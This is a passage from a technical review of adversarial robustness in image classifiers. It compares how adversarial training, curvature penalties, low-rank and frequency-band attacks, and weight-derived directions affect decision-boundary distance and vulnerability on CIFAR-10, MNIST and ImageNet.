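| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Adversarial training gave little protection against the generative attack. Training on generative attacks instead gave little protection against ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the generative attack to 26.66%, but accuracy under PGD was only 3.21%. Training on both kinds of attack protected against each nearly as well as training on that kind alone, so the two kinds of robustness do not seem to conflict.

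However, a small change to the code can change many pixels by large amounts. The generative attack therefore has no fixed pixel budget, so it can succeed even if adversarial training increased the distance to the decision boundary in on-manifold directions. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder also produced blurred images, as the researchers acknowledge, so the blur may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

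The second approximation avoids these problems. The attacker adds an ordinary ℓ2 perturbation within either the top principal components of each class's training images, in which the images vary most, or the same number of bottom ones. Against a standard CIFAR-10 network, attacks in the top 500 components reduced accuracy to 12%, and attacks in the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%. This comparison leaves out the roughly 2,000 components between the two groups, where much of the gradient may lie, whereas Shamir and colleagues let the attacker use every off-manifold direction at once. That difference may explain why attacks in the top components were more effective here, even though Shamir and colleagues found that off-manifold examples lie closer to the image.

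After adversarial training, attacks in the top and bottom 1,000 components reduced accuracy to 58.74% and 66.43%, respectively. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the top components were again more vulnerable, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two figures. They also report an accuracy of 73.22% under a full-dimensional PGD attack. Both subspace attacks lowered accuracy further, so either the budgets differed or the full-dimensional attack was too weak. The network's reported accuracy on unmodified images, 95.71%, is also higher than the standard network's 92.14%, which is unusual for adversarial training. These figures are too inconsistent to establish how much less protection the top components received.

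The paper also reports that adding adversarial perturbations to the images, computed against an adversarially trained network, visibly increased the smallest eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix but not the largest. The researchers take this to mean that adversarial training concentrates on low-variance directions. But random noise would have the same effect, because any small amount of extra variance is large compared with the smallest eigenvalues and negligible compared with the largest. The measurements by Li and colleagues support the general claim better, although they also show that "ignores" is too strong for the main components, along which the boundary still moved more than twice as far away.

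### Classification and attack in the same directions

The Melamed theorem describes vulnerable directions that are useless for classification. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue nearly the opposite, that networks are most vulnerable in the directions they use to classify. If they are right, no training method could remove these directions without making the network less accurate.

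They computed the shortest perturbations for many images with DeepFool, stacked them into a matrix and ranked its singular vectors. The top-ranked vectors are the directions that attacks on different images share most. Then they projected ordinary images onto these directions. In many cases, the network needed only a small number of them to classify the images nearly as well as before, while the same number of low-ranked directions was not enough. DeepFool attacks confined to each subspace needed shorter perturbations where the projected images still contained recognisable objects than where they did not.

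Individual directions also behaved like simple class detectors. Adding a mild pattern of diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made one CIFAR-10 network predict a frog, and the pattern had a similar effect on almost any image, whether new or from the training set. The network had learned to use the pattern as evidence for the frog class. On this account, universal perturbations exist because networks add up evidence from fixed patterns largely independently of the rest of the image.

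To test whether suppressing these directions helps, Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels on each side, then enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet. This removes fine detail and, with it, many of the directions that attacks use. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. The fooling rate of perturbations computed for the original network fell from 100% to 41.65%, but rose to 74.80% when the perturbations were made five times as long and to 88.30% when they were made ten times as long, which was still only about 1.5% of the length of the images. New attacks computed for the smaller images were as effective as before, so the defence had only reduced the effect of the old perturbations.

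Jetley and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network. Resizing the images leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, while adversarial training changes how the network responds to each direction. Their experiment also shows only which directions a particular network uses, not whether a network could classify accurately without them. In the frequency experiments, a CIFAR-10 network learned to classify images without the fine detail that standard networks depend on, with little loss of accuracy.

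### What each direction costs to give up

Li and colleagues provide a way to estimate that downside for low-variance directions. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 images projected onto their principal components and tested it on the original images.

| Training | Error on unmodified images | Average perturbation length |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 components | 5.92% | 0.090 |
| Top 800 components | 6.97% | 0.160 |
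| Top 300 components | 11.71% | 0.256 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 21.22% | 0.664 |

The 2,272 components with the least variance account for only 0.6% of the total, and a network trained and tested without them had an error rate about one percentage point higher. Removing the next 500 as well raised the error rate by nearly five more points. So removing the directions that real images hardly use does reduce accuracy, unlike in the Melamed model, but for most of them the loss is small.

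Discarding low-variance directions is also not enough to reproduce the effect of adversarial training. By the linear estimate, training on the top 300 components reduced the boundary distance inside that subspace from 0.45 to 0.30, while adversarial training raised it to 1.03. This increase probably accounts for most of adversarial training's extra loss of accuracy.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, tested this division of costs at many strengths of robust training. They start from a penalty on gradient length, which splits into two terms:

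loss + λ‖on-manifold gradient‖² + λ‖off-manifold gradient‖².

The network needs some on-manifold gradient to give different classes different scores, so reducing it conflicts with the loss. The off-manifold gradient does not affect the scores of the data, so training can reduce it without this conflict. Off-manifold sensitivity should therefore fall first, and accuracy should suffer only when on-manifold sensitivity falls too.

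The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with random noise, and with ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder and measured how much random on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same size changed the networks' outputs. The results followed the same pattern for all three methods. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise. As training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Under still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

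This is the best available support for the idea that adversarial training can nearly remove vulnerability along uninformative directions but can only move the boundary farther away along informative ones. It also limits Jetley and colleagues' argument to the directions a classifier needs, since off-manifold sensitivity fell considerably before accuracy did. But the experiment used random noise, which measures average sensitivity over many directions. A few off-manifold directions could remain highly vulnerable and barely affect the average, so the experiment does not show that a worst-case attack confined to off-manifold directions would fail.

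A direction seems to survive adversarial training because it helps tell the classes apart, not merely because it lies on the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST images and found that adversarial training made a network far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The letter is part of every image, so changing it need not move an image off the manifold, but it contains no information about the class.

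A perfect classifier would also keep its informative directions. If a perturbation turned an image of a plane into one of a bird, a network that still predicted "plane" would be wrong. Srinivas and colleagues call such networks excessively robust. In these directions, a larger distance to the decision boundary is an improvement only up to the point where the image belongs to another class.

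## Boundary distance and curvature around single inputs

The subspaces in the last few sections were the same for every image. An attacker targeting one image can instead use whichever directions bring that image closest to the decision boundary. Plotting the boundary in a plane through the image is an unreliable way to find these directions, because the same boundary can look sharply curved in one plane and flat in another, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues illustrate. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues instead searched for these directions one at a time, in both standard and adversarially trained networks.

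### Searching for close directions

They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. The main comparison was between two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The search treats each image x separately:

1. Find the shortest perturbation δ that changes the prediction and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
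2. Save it as the first direction.
3. Search again, but only among perturbations at right angles to all the saved ones.
4. Stop after 50 directions.

In each round, an optimiser minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term favours perturbations that raise the loss a lot, and the second favours short ones. A binary search sets the weight κ. The optimiser cannot guarantee the shortest perturbation, so the distances are upper bounds.

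The search is also greedy, so it takes the best direction available in each round without considering later rounds. The boundary might be closer overall along another set of 50 directions.

### Distances before and after training

The table shows the share of images for which a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length along the first or tenth direction reaches the boundary. The shares are calculated from accuracies in the paper's appendix, and those accuracies appear to be scaled by each network's accuracy on unmodified images.

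| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

Interpolating between the rows gives rough median distances to the boundary. In the standard network, they are about 0.11 along the first direction and 0.17 along the tenth. In the adversarially trained network, they are about 0.84 and 1.5. Adversarial training moved the boundary to roughly eight times as far away along the first direction and nine times along the tenth.

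In both networks, the distance rose most over the first few directions and slowly after that. The search found all 50 directions for every image. A pair of much larger WideResNet-70-16 networks behaved similarly, although the boundary was farther away in the adversarially trained one than in the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

For a single image, adversarial training seems to shrink vulnerability directions rather than remove them. Many directions still lead to a nearby decision boundary, though it is farther away than without adversarial training. However, Paiton and colleagues searched each network separately and did not test one network's directions on the other. The adversarially trained network could have an entirely different set of these directions, in which case training would have replaced the original ones.

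The result also does not show that a small subspace works on many images. Each search saves 50 directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space, so the 5,000 directions from 100 images could together span the whole space. A network can have many directions around every image in which the decision boundary is close, even if none of them is universal.

The slow growth also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 2 reached the standard network's boundary for 98% of digits along the first direction but for only about 5% along the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or white, which leaves the optimiser little room to change them.

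Some of the larger perturbations are easy to see. On CIFAR-10, they became noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the standard one. Length does not fully predict visibility. One perturbation of length 1.12 made a ship look somewhat like a car, but a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length 1.2.

### Between the saved directions

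The boundary could be close along the saved directions but far away in directions between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the first k saved ones and used a binary search to find where each met the boundary. They calculated a distance coefficient by dividing the largest distance in this sample by the largest distance along the k saved directions.

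The coefficients were consistently smaller for the adversarially trained network, so its boundary distance varied less within the subspace. The researchers left out random directions that met the boundary only outside the valid pixel range. These made up to 60% of the random directions for the standard network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The omitted distances were probably among the largest. If so, both sets of coefficients are too low, probably more so for the standard network.

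A small coefficient helps an attacker who knows the subspace but has to guess a direction within it, because a wrong guess then requires less extra perturbation length. It does not raise the subspace's fooling rate, because that rate is defined for the best possible attacker, who only needs the nearest boundary point.

### More classes nearby

Adversarial training also changed which classes lie across the boundary. For each original class, Paiton and colleagues recorded the classes the network predicted after the saved perturbations and calculated the entropy of their distribution. The entropy is zero if every perturbation leads to the same class and highest if the perturbations lead to all nine other classes equally often.

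| Original class | Change in entropy | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | +0.57 | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| Cat | +0.41 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Frog | +0.39 | 1.12 | 1.51 |
| Dog | +0.31 | 1.51 | 1.82 |
| Car | +0.25 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Horse | +0.15 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Airplane | +0.11 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| Truck | +0.09 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Bird | −0.13 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Ship | −0.35 | 1.74 | 1.39 |

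Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes, and on average from 1.52 to 1.70. In the WideResNets, it rose for only six classes, and the average went from 1.59 to 1.66. With ten images per class, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

The researchers take the greater variety of classes to mean that closeness in the input space reflects similarity of meaning less well after adversarial training. It may also arise because the perturbations are several times longer and can reach regions that were previously out of range. Universal perturbations also pushed images into more classes after adversarial training.

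### How many directions a flat boundary allows

Even a linear classifier has several orthogonal directions along which its boundary is fairly close. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that at most 1/α² orthogonal directions can each have an alignment of α or more with the gradient. If a flat boundary is a distance m away, a step in a direction with alignment α reaches it after a distance of m/α. If steps in ten orthogonal directions all reach the boundary, the longest must therefore be at least √10 ≈ 3.2 times m.

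In both ResNet-50s, the median distance along the tenth direction was only 1.6 to 1.8 times the median along the first. One flat boundary cannot easily explain this, but a CIFAR-10 image has boundaries with nine other classes. If all nine were flat, an exact greedy search would find at most nine directions, because each round would remove one dimension from the space their gradients span. The 50 directions suggest that the boundaries curve, even after adversarial training, though inexact searches and the pixel limits could account for some of the extra directions.

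*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) used the first-order method to count up to 100 directions per image for ImageNet networks. In a standard Inception v3, it found more than 50 directions for 30% of images. In a version trained on single-step perturbations, it found none for about 80% of images at the larger budgets, but at least 90 for most of the others.

The zeros are consistent with gradient masking, in which the gradient at the image no longer points towards the perturbations that cause errors, so they do not show that adversarial training removed the vulnerability directions. On that adversarially trained network, a single-step attack produced a 26.6% error rate, but the same kind of attack produced 64.8% when it started with a small random step.

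Paiton and colleagues also object that the first-order method clips pixel values to the valid range after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. When they tried the method on 100 MNIST images, no two directions remained exactly at right angles. The effect may be smaller on photographs, because MNIST is an extreme case in which many pixels are at the limits of the range.

### Measuring how the boundary bends

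To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues took a point on the boundary between classes i and j, where the two class scores are equal. The boundary's principal curvatures at that point measure how fast it bends away from its tangent plane along a set of perpendicular directions. They are all zero for a flat boundary and all 1/r for a sphere of radius r. For CIFAR-10, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures.

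The calculation requires second derivatives, so the researchers used networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs. They examined 50 images and ten saved directions for each. They found the curvature within a subspace by restricting the matrix that gives the principal curvatures to that subspace.

They tested the method on spheres, where it was accurate almost to machine precision, and report that two earlier formulas failed the same test. One formula's entire average error on the spheres comes from returning an extra curvature of zero, which would barely matter in 3,072 dimensions.

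Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near the saved perturbations and between pairs of test images. The boundary bent more within the subspaces of saved directions than within random ones, and the two kinds of training also differed most there. Measurements in random subspaces therefore underestimate the flattening in the directions an attacker would choose. Paiton and colleagues plot the curvatures but don't state typical values, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

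Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already found flattening by a different measure. They trained standard ResNet-18 networks for a few more epochs on adversarial examples, which isolates the effect of those examples better than training a new network would. They then estimated the curvature of the loss at 100 test images by comparing gradients a short distance apart. The curvature fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

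Attack results also reflected the flattening. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network classified 38.0% of images correctly under a single-step attack but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, it classified 61.0% correctly under the single-step attack and 56.9% under PGD. The gradient at the original image now predicted the worst perturbation much better.

Whether adversarial training makes the loss more linear around an input depends on the attack used in training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures how far the loss at a perturbed image is from a linear prediction, and reports that the loss becomes more linear as the number of PGD steps in training increases. Training on single-step perturbations can have the opposite effect, as the Inception network's masked gradients show. Recent work on fast, single-step training still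 aims to prevent this. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) changes the training loss and attributes the resulting gain in robustness to a smoother loss around each image.

### Whether flattening makes networks robust

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that reduced curvature is a main cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces. They approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function. If the loss must rise by c to change the prediction, the gradient has length g and the largest curvature is ν, the shortest successful perturbation has a length of at least

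(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = g = 1, a loss with almost no curvature gives a minimum length of about 1. A curvature of 4 halves it to 0.5, because the loss gets steeper along the way.

To test the argument, they fine-tuned standard networks with a curvature penalty, called CURE, instead of training on adversarial examples. The penalty is the squared change in the loss gradient over a short step in the direction of the gradient's signs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

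| Network and images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unmodified images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unmodified images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training but was 4 to 7 points behind. An attack that doesn't use gradients did no better than PGD against the WideResNet, so masked gradients probably don't explain its robustness.

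But lower curvature may not be the only reason CURE worked. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) compares several methods on CIFAR-100 using ResNet-18. Its normalised curvature is the curvature divided by the gradient's length, so rescaling the function does not change it. The last column shows accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the same budget used in the adversarial training.

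| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% |

The low-curvature design, which uses smooth units and limits how much each layer can amplify its input, made the network almost as flat as adversarial training did, but raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 points. Every method that gave substantial robustness, including CURE, also halved the gradient's length. Flattening helped more at larger attack budgets. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2.

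Shorter gradients therefore seem to provide most of the protection against small perturbations, as in the experiments that penalised gradient length directly. Low curvature keeps the gradient from growing again a short distance from the image.

### What flattening implies for subspace attacks

A flatter boundary should make the first-order theory of subspace attacks reliable at larger budgets. This is an inference from the theory's smoothness conditions, and none of these experiments compared predicted and measured fooling rates to test it. The lower bound in Theorem 3 of Dohmatob and colleagues holds only up to a budget of αβ/L. For a given alignment α, this limit rises if the gradient's maximum rate of change, L, falls by a larger factor than its minimum length, β.

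The normalised curvatures in the table approximate L/β, so they give a rough estimate of the gain. For an alignment of 0.5, the limit would rise about fourfold, from 0.5/271 ≈ 0.002 to 0.5/64 ≈ 0.008, but both limits are far below the attacks' budget of 0.1. The theorem assumes the worst curvature in any direction, and a real attack may encounter much less, so the theorem's predictions could still hold well beyond the guaranteed range.

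Adversarial training both flattens the boundary and moves it farther away. If it enlarged the whole pattern of boundaries around an image eightfold, every distance would be multiplied by eight and every curvature divided by eight. First-order predictions would then hold at budgets eight times as large, but the attacker would also need budgets eight times as large, so the predictions would be no more accurate at the boundary than before. Flattening of this kind is part of shrinking the vulnerability. To show that the boundary had become straighter at the distances that matter, an experimenter would have to find that curvature times boundary distance had fallen.

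If curvature has fallen, low alignment is better evidence that training removed the vulnerability in a subspace, because curvature is then less likely to make short perturbations work there despite the low alignment. The 50 directions around each image are a reason for caution, since most of them would not exist if the boundaries were flat.

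## Attacks and training confined to a few dimensions

The decision boundary is close to each image in many directions, but these directions may differ from one image to the next. Low-rank attacks allow for this because they limit a perturbation's complexity but don't fix its directions in advance.

### Perturbations of limited rank

One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image is a 32 × 32 matrix. A rank-one matrix, such as a horizontal stripe, a checkerboard or a single bright pixel, is a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern. A matrix has rank at most r if it is the sum of r rank-one matrices.

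A subspace attack combines k fixed patterns, while a rank-r attack can combine any r rank-one patterns and choose different ones for each image. The perturbations allowed in a rank-r attack do not form a linear subspace, because adding two matrices of rank 3 can give a matrix of rank 6. They also span the whole input space, since every single-pixel change has rank one. A successful low-rank attack therefore does not show that any small subspace V has a high fooling rate.

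Restricting the perturbation's rank is also a fairly mild limit on the attacker. Against a linear classifier, the best rank-r perturbation keeps the r largest singular components of the gradient in each channel. Even if the gradient is pure random noise, the largest three of its 32 singular components account for nearly 30% of its squared length. The best rank-3 perturbation then has an alignment of about 0.54 with the gradient, so a rank-3 attacker needs a perturbation less than twice as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

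*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) compares low-rank and ordinary PGD on two standard and eight adversarially trained networks. It uses 5,000 images from each dataset, ten attack steps, and ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy, which the paper defines as the share of predictions that the attack leaves unchanged. The table labels each adversarially trained network by the first author of the work it comes from. The low-rank attacks in the second and third columns of figures started from a single-step attack on the same network, which was the most effective of three starting points against the robust networks.

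| Network | Ordinary PGD | Half the full rank, equal ℓ2 norm | A tenth of the full rank, equal ℓ2 norm | A tenth of the full rank, equal nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang | 85.0% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi | 80.1% | 80.9% | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Augustin | 81.3% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Rice | 69.8% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 50.8% |
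| ImageNet, standard | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, Liu | 67.5% | 68.6% | 69.2% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom | 42.5% | 44.6% | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| ImageNet, Salman | 39.9% | 42.6% | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, Wong | 30.4% | 32.6% | 34.7% | 14.6% |

The attack used a tenth of the rank and the same ℓ2 norm, yet it fooled the adversarially trained networks on only 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points fewer images than ordinary PGD. Truncating an ordinary PGD perturbation to the same rank worked about as well. The half-rank attack did slightly better than ordinary PGD against the standard CIFAR-10 network. An unrestricted attacker could have used the same perturbations, so ordinary PGD must have missed some that worked.

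The ImageNet accuracies are surprisingly low for such a small budget. In the frequency experiments, a robust ImageNet network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, twelve times as large, still classified 35.16% of images correctly under attack. The accuracies may therefore count images that the networks misclassified before the attack, although the paper's definition excludes them. If so, subtracting the accuracies from 100% overstates the fooling rate, but the differences between attacks on the same network remain valid.

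The last column measures perturbation size differently, using the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, averaged here over the colour channels. If an ordinary perturbation had 32 equal singular values, a rank-3 perturbation with three equal ones and the same nuclear norm would have an ℓ2 norm √(32/3) ≈ 3.3 times as large. So the low-rank attack's large advantage in this column does not mean that it is stronger at an equal ℓ2 budget.

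Savostianova and colleagues found that ordinary PGD perturbations had smaller nuclear norms against adversarially trained networks than against standard ones. At a fixed ℓ2 length, a smaller nuclear norm means that fewer row-and-column patterns make up most of the perturbation. This fits the shift towards smooth perturbations on CIFAR-10, since a few such patterns can approximate a smooth image well. Each image may still have its own patterns, so the result does not show whether adversarial training shrinks the vulnerability directions or replaces them.

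*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* includes a proof that perturbations are low-rank, but only in the sense that the class-score gradients at one image span a small space. That space is small however the network was trained, and a single gradient in it can still be a full-rank matrix when arranged as an image.

### Searching a learned set of directions

Most of the experiments in the same paper concern attackers who see only the predicted class. The experiments compare searching all pixel directions with searching only the outputs of a decoder, a small network that turns short codes into perturbation directions. The decoder was trained on a standard network's gradients on separate images. Because it is nonlinear, its outputs lie on a curved surface instead of in a linear subspace.

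Three of the paper's target networks are adversarially trained. The paper describes a fourth the same way, but that one uses defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. The table also includes a standard network for comparison. The bird networks are ResNet-50s that distinguish 200 species. The fooling rates are for an ℓ2 budget of 2 on the bird images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet.

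| Target network | Fooled, all directions | Fooled, learned directions | Median length, all directions | Median length, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard | 34% | 80% | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| Birds, TRADES | 26% | 76% | 2.95 | 0.88 |
| Birds, distillation | 43% | 72% | 2.65 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 42% | 53% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet, adversarially trained | 24% | 41% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

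These figures come from one of four versions of the method, which differ in how they weight the gradients used to train the decoder. The other versions gave similar results.

The search over all directions underestimates the fooling rate because it has a limited number of queries and uses many of them on unhelpful directions. The restricted search fooled the TRADES network on 76% of images, so the true full-dimensional rate at that perturbation budget is at least 76%, not the 26% that the full search found. The comparison shows how much the learned directions help a search, but not how much closer the decision boundary is along them.

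The learned directions helped about equally before and after adversarial training. The median perturbation found using all directions was 3.2 times as long as the median found using the learned directions for the standard bird network, and 3.4 times as long for the TRADES network. This is what one would expect if adversarial training only shrinks the vulnerability directions. Removing them completely should have erased the advantage of directions learned from a standard network, unless those directions help only because they produce smoother perturbations than random pixel noise.

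However, the training seems to have had little effect. The TRADES network was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, yet perturbations of length 0.88 or less fooled it on half the attacked images. Its fooling rate in the learned directions was only four percentage points below the standard network's, on a test that normally used 100 images. The ImageNet results use better-established robust networks, but the paper doesn't compare them with a standard network attacked in the same norm.

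A further test replaced the decoder with a linear subspace, the top 9,024 principal components of gradients from the same 9,000 images and reference network. Searching this subspace was about as effective as searching all directions, and clearly worse than using the decoder. But 9,000 gradients have at most 9,000 nonzero principal components, so unless the researchers treated the colour channels separately, the subspace contained all the sampled gradients. A random search within it would give little preference to the strongest directions. The result shows that a large linear subspace is a poor guide for this kind of search, but it does not show that a small subspace of dominant gradient directions would fail. Dohmatob and colleagues successfully attacked MNIST networks along a single principal component.

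### Training within a fixed subspace

Both low-rank papers suggest using low-rank perturbations to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, but neither reports training a network this way. Even if low-rank attacks succeed, training on them may not protect against unrestricted attacks, because a network can be robust to perturbations within one subspace and still be vulnerable to others of the same size.

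For example, in the linear classifier with 10,000 pixel weights of ±0.01, an unrestricted attacker could bring a score of 0.5 to zero with an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5. If training sets the weights of 100 pixels to zero, changing those pixels no longer affects the score, but the attacker can still bring it to zero by changing the other 9,900 with a perturbation of length only about 0.503.

The same result holds in the theoretical model of Xiao and colleagues, where adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on a direction by increasing the fitted variance in that direction. When the training perturbations lie in the top q principal components of the data, the fitted variance in all other directions stays the same, so the classifier relies on those directions as much as before.

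Xiao and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations in the top or bottom principal components and attacked them with full-dimensional PGD. They report that these networks were less robust than networks given ordinary adversarial training. Training with perturbations in the top 100 components produced their highest accuracy on unmodified images, 96.17%, so these perturbations acted more like extra training data than a defence.

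On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training within the bottom 3,000 of the 3,072 components gave 42.89% accuracy under full-dimensional attack. The paper compares this with 24.60% for ordinary adversarial training, which would mean leaving out the top 72 components greatly improved the defence. But elsewhere it reports 43.92% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network. If that is the right comparison, leaving out those components lowered accuracy by about one point.

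### Training in one frequency band

Maiya and colleagues tested which fixed directions a network becomes robust to when it is trained against perturbations in others. They divided the 64 frequencies of the discrete cosine transform into four equal bands, trained a separate network against perturbations in each band, and attacked each network in all four. They also trained 64 networks per dataset, each against a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency.

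On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, training against middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training against low frequencies protected against a narrower range. The paper shows these results as heat maps without stating values, so it is uncertain how much protection carries over. Some of the carryover may occur because the ℓ∞ perturbations spread slightly beyond their assigned frequencies.

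Adversarial training restricted to low-frequency perturbations protected networks against low-frequency attacks. This contradicts an earlier claim that such training does not work, which was based on non-adversarial perturbations. Training can therefore reduce the low-frequency vulnerability that remains after ordinary adversarial training. The networks remain sensitive to low frequencies for another reason, such as the useful information in them.

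Maiya and colleagues also mixed low- and high-frequency perturbations in different proportions. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies generally made the networks more robust but less accurate on unmodified images. On ImageNet, however, robustness fell steeply when low frequencies received 90% of the weight. They attribute this drop to neglecting the lower part of the high-frequency half, which ImageNet networks also use. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as the weight moved to low frequencies, because high frequencies matter more for that dataset.

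The researchers conclude that a network needs adversarial training only in the frequencies that matter most. When they favoured some of the four bands over others, the networks trained mainly against low frequencies behaved most like those with ordinary adversarial training. But by their formula even the least favoured band received a quarter of the perturbation budget, so no band was left out and the evidence is weaker than their conclusion. The steep declines suggest that leaving out a useful band makes the network vulnerable to attack.

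Band-limited training can therefore leave a network vulnerable in other directions, much as universal adversarial training protects against perturbations shared across images but not against image-specific ones. This resembles replacement, since the attacker's best directions change. It would be full replacement only if attacks at other frequencies became more effective than they are against a standard network, which the published comparisons between bands do not establish.

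### Reading sensitive directions from the weights

A defence that computes a few new directions for each image avoids the main weakness of a fixed subspace. Johnson and Rim compute such directions from the network's weights and which units are active, using what they call a low-rank Householder expansion.

For any particular vector z, applying a ReLU layer has the same effect as subtracting a single component:

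ReLU(z) = z − v(vᵀz),

where v contains only the negative entries of z, scaled to length 1. For z = (1, −3, −4), v is (0, −0.6, −0.8) and vᵀz is 5. Subtracting 5v = (0, −3, −4) leaves (1, 0, 0), as required.

Applying this to every ReLU layer separates the network into two parts. One is the linear map that would remain if all the ReLUs were absent. The other is a correction that depends on the image and whose rank is at most the number of ReLU layers. To find the input directions to which this correction responds, the method does the following for an image:

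1. Run the image through the network and record z just before each ReLU layer.
2. Compute v for each of these layers.
3. Multiply v by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and all earlier ones, ignoring the ReLUs, to carry it back to the input.

This gives one input direction per ReLU layer. The MNIST network has three ReLU layers, two convolutional and one fully connected. It also has two max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), each pooling layer is equivalent to two more ReLU layers, which makes seven directions in total in a 784-dimensional input space.

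The expansion is exact at the original image but only approximate nearby. If z changes to (1, −2.5, −4) and v stays the same, the formula gives (1, 0.32, −0.24), while a real ReLU layer still gives (1, 0, 0). The seven directions are therefore not simply the gradients of the class scores, and they become less reliable as the perturbation grows.

Removing these seven directions from adversarial perturbations made most of them fail, but the directions were much less effective when used alone. Johnson and Rim moved each image along one direction at a time, by up to 30% of the image's length. This fooled the standard network on 7.79% of images, compared with about 1.88% for random directions. AutoAttack, a standard set of four full-dimensional attacks, succeeded on 28.01% with perturbations a third as long. Successful perturbations evidently combine several of the seven directions, or combine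 them with directions outside the subspace.

### Protection from seven directions per image

To train a robust network, Johnson and Rim calculate how the correction from each ReLU layer affects the class scores. They add a random multiple of that effect, between −1 and 1, to the scores and penalise the network if its prediction changes. They recompute the effects for each image as the weights change. This requires no search for an adversarial perturbation, so an epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps.

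The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The budget is relative to the image's ℓ2 norm, so 0.1 means a perturbation with a tenth of that norm. A typical MNIST image has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.2.

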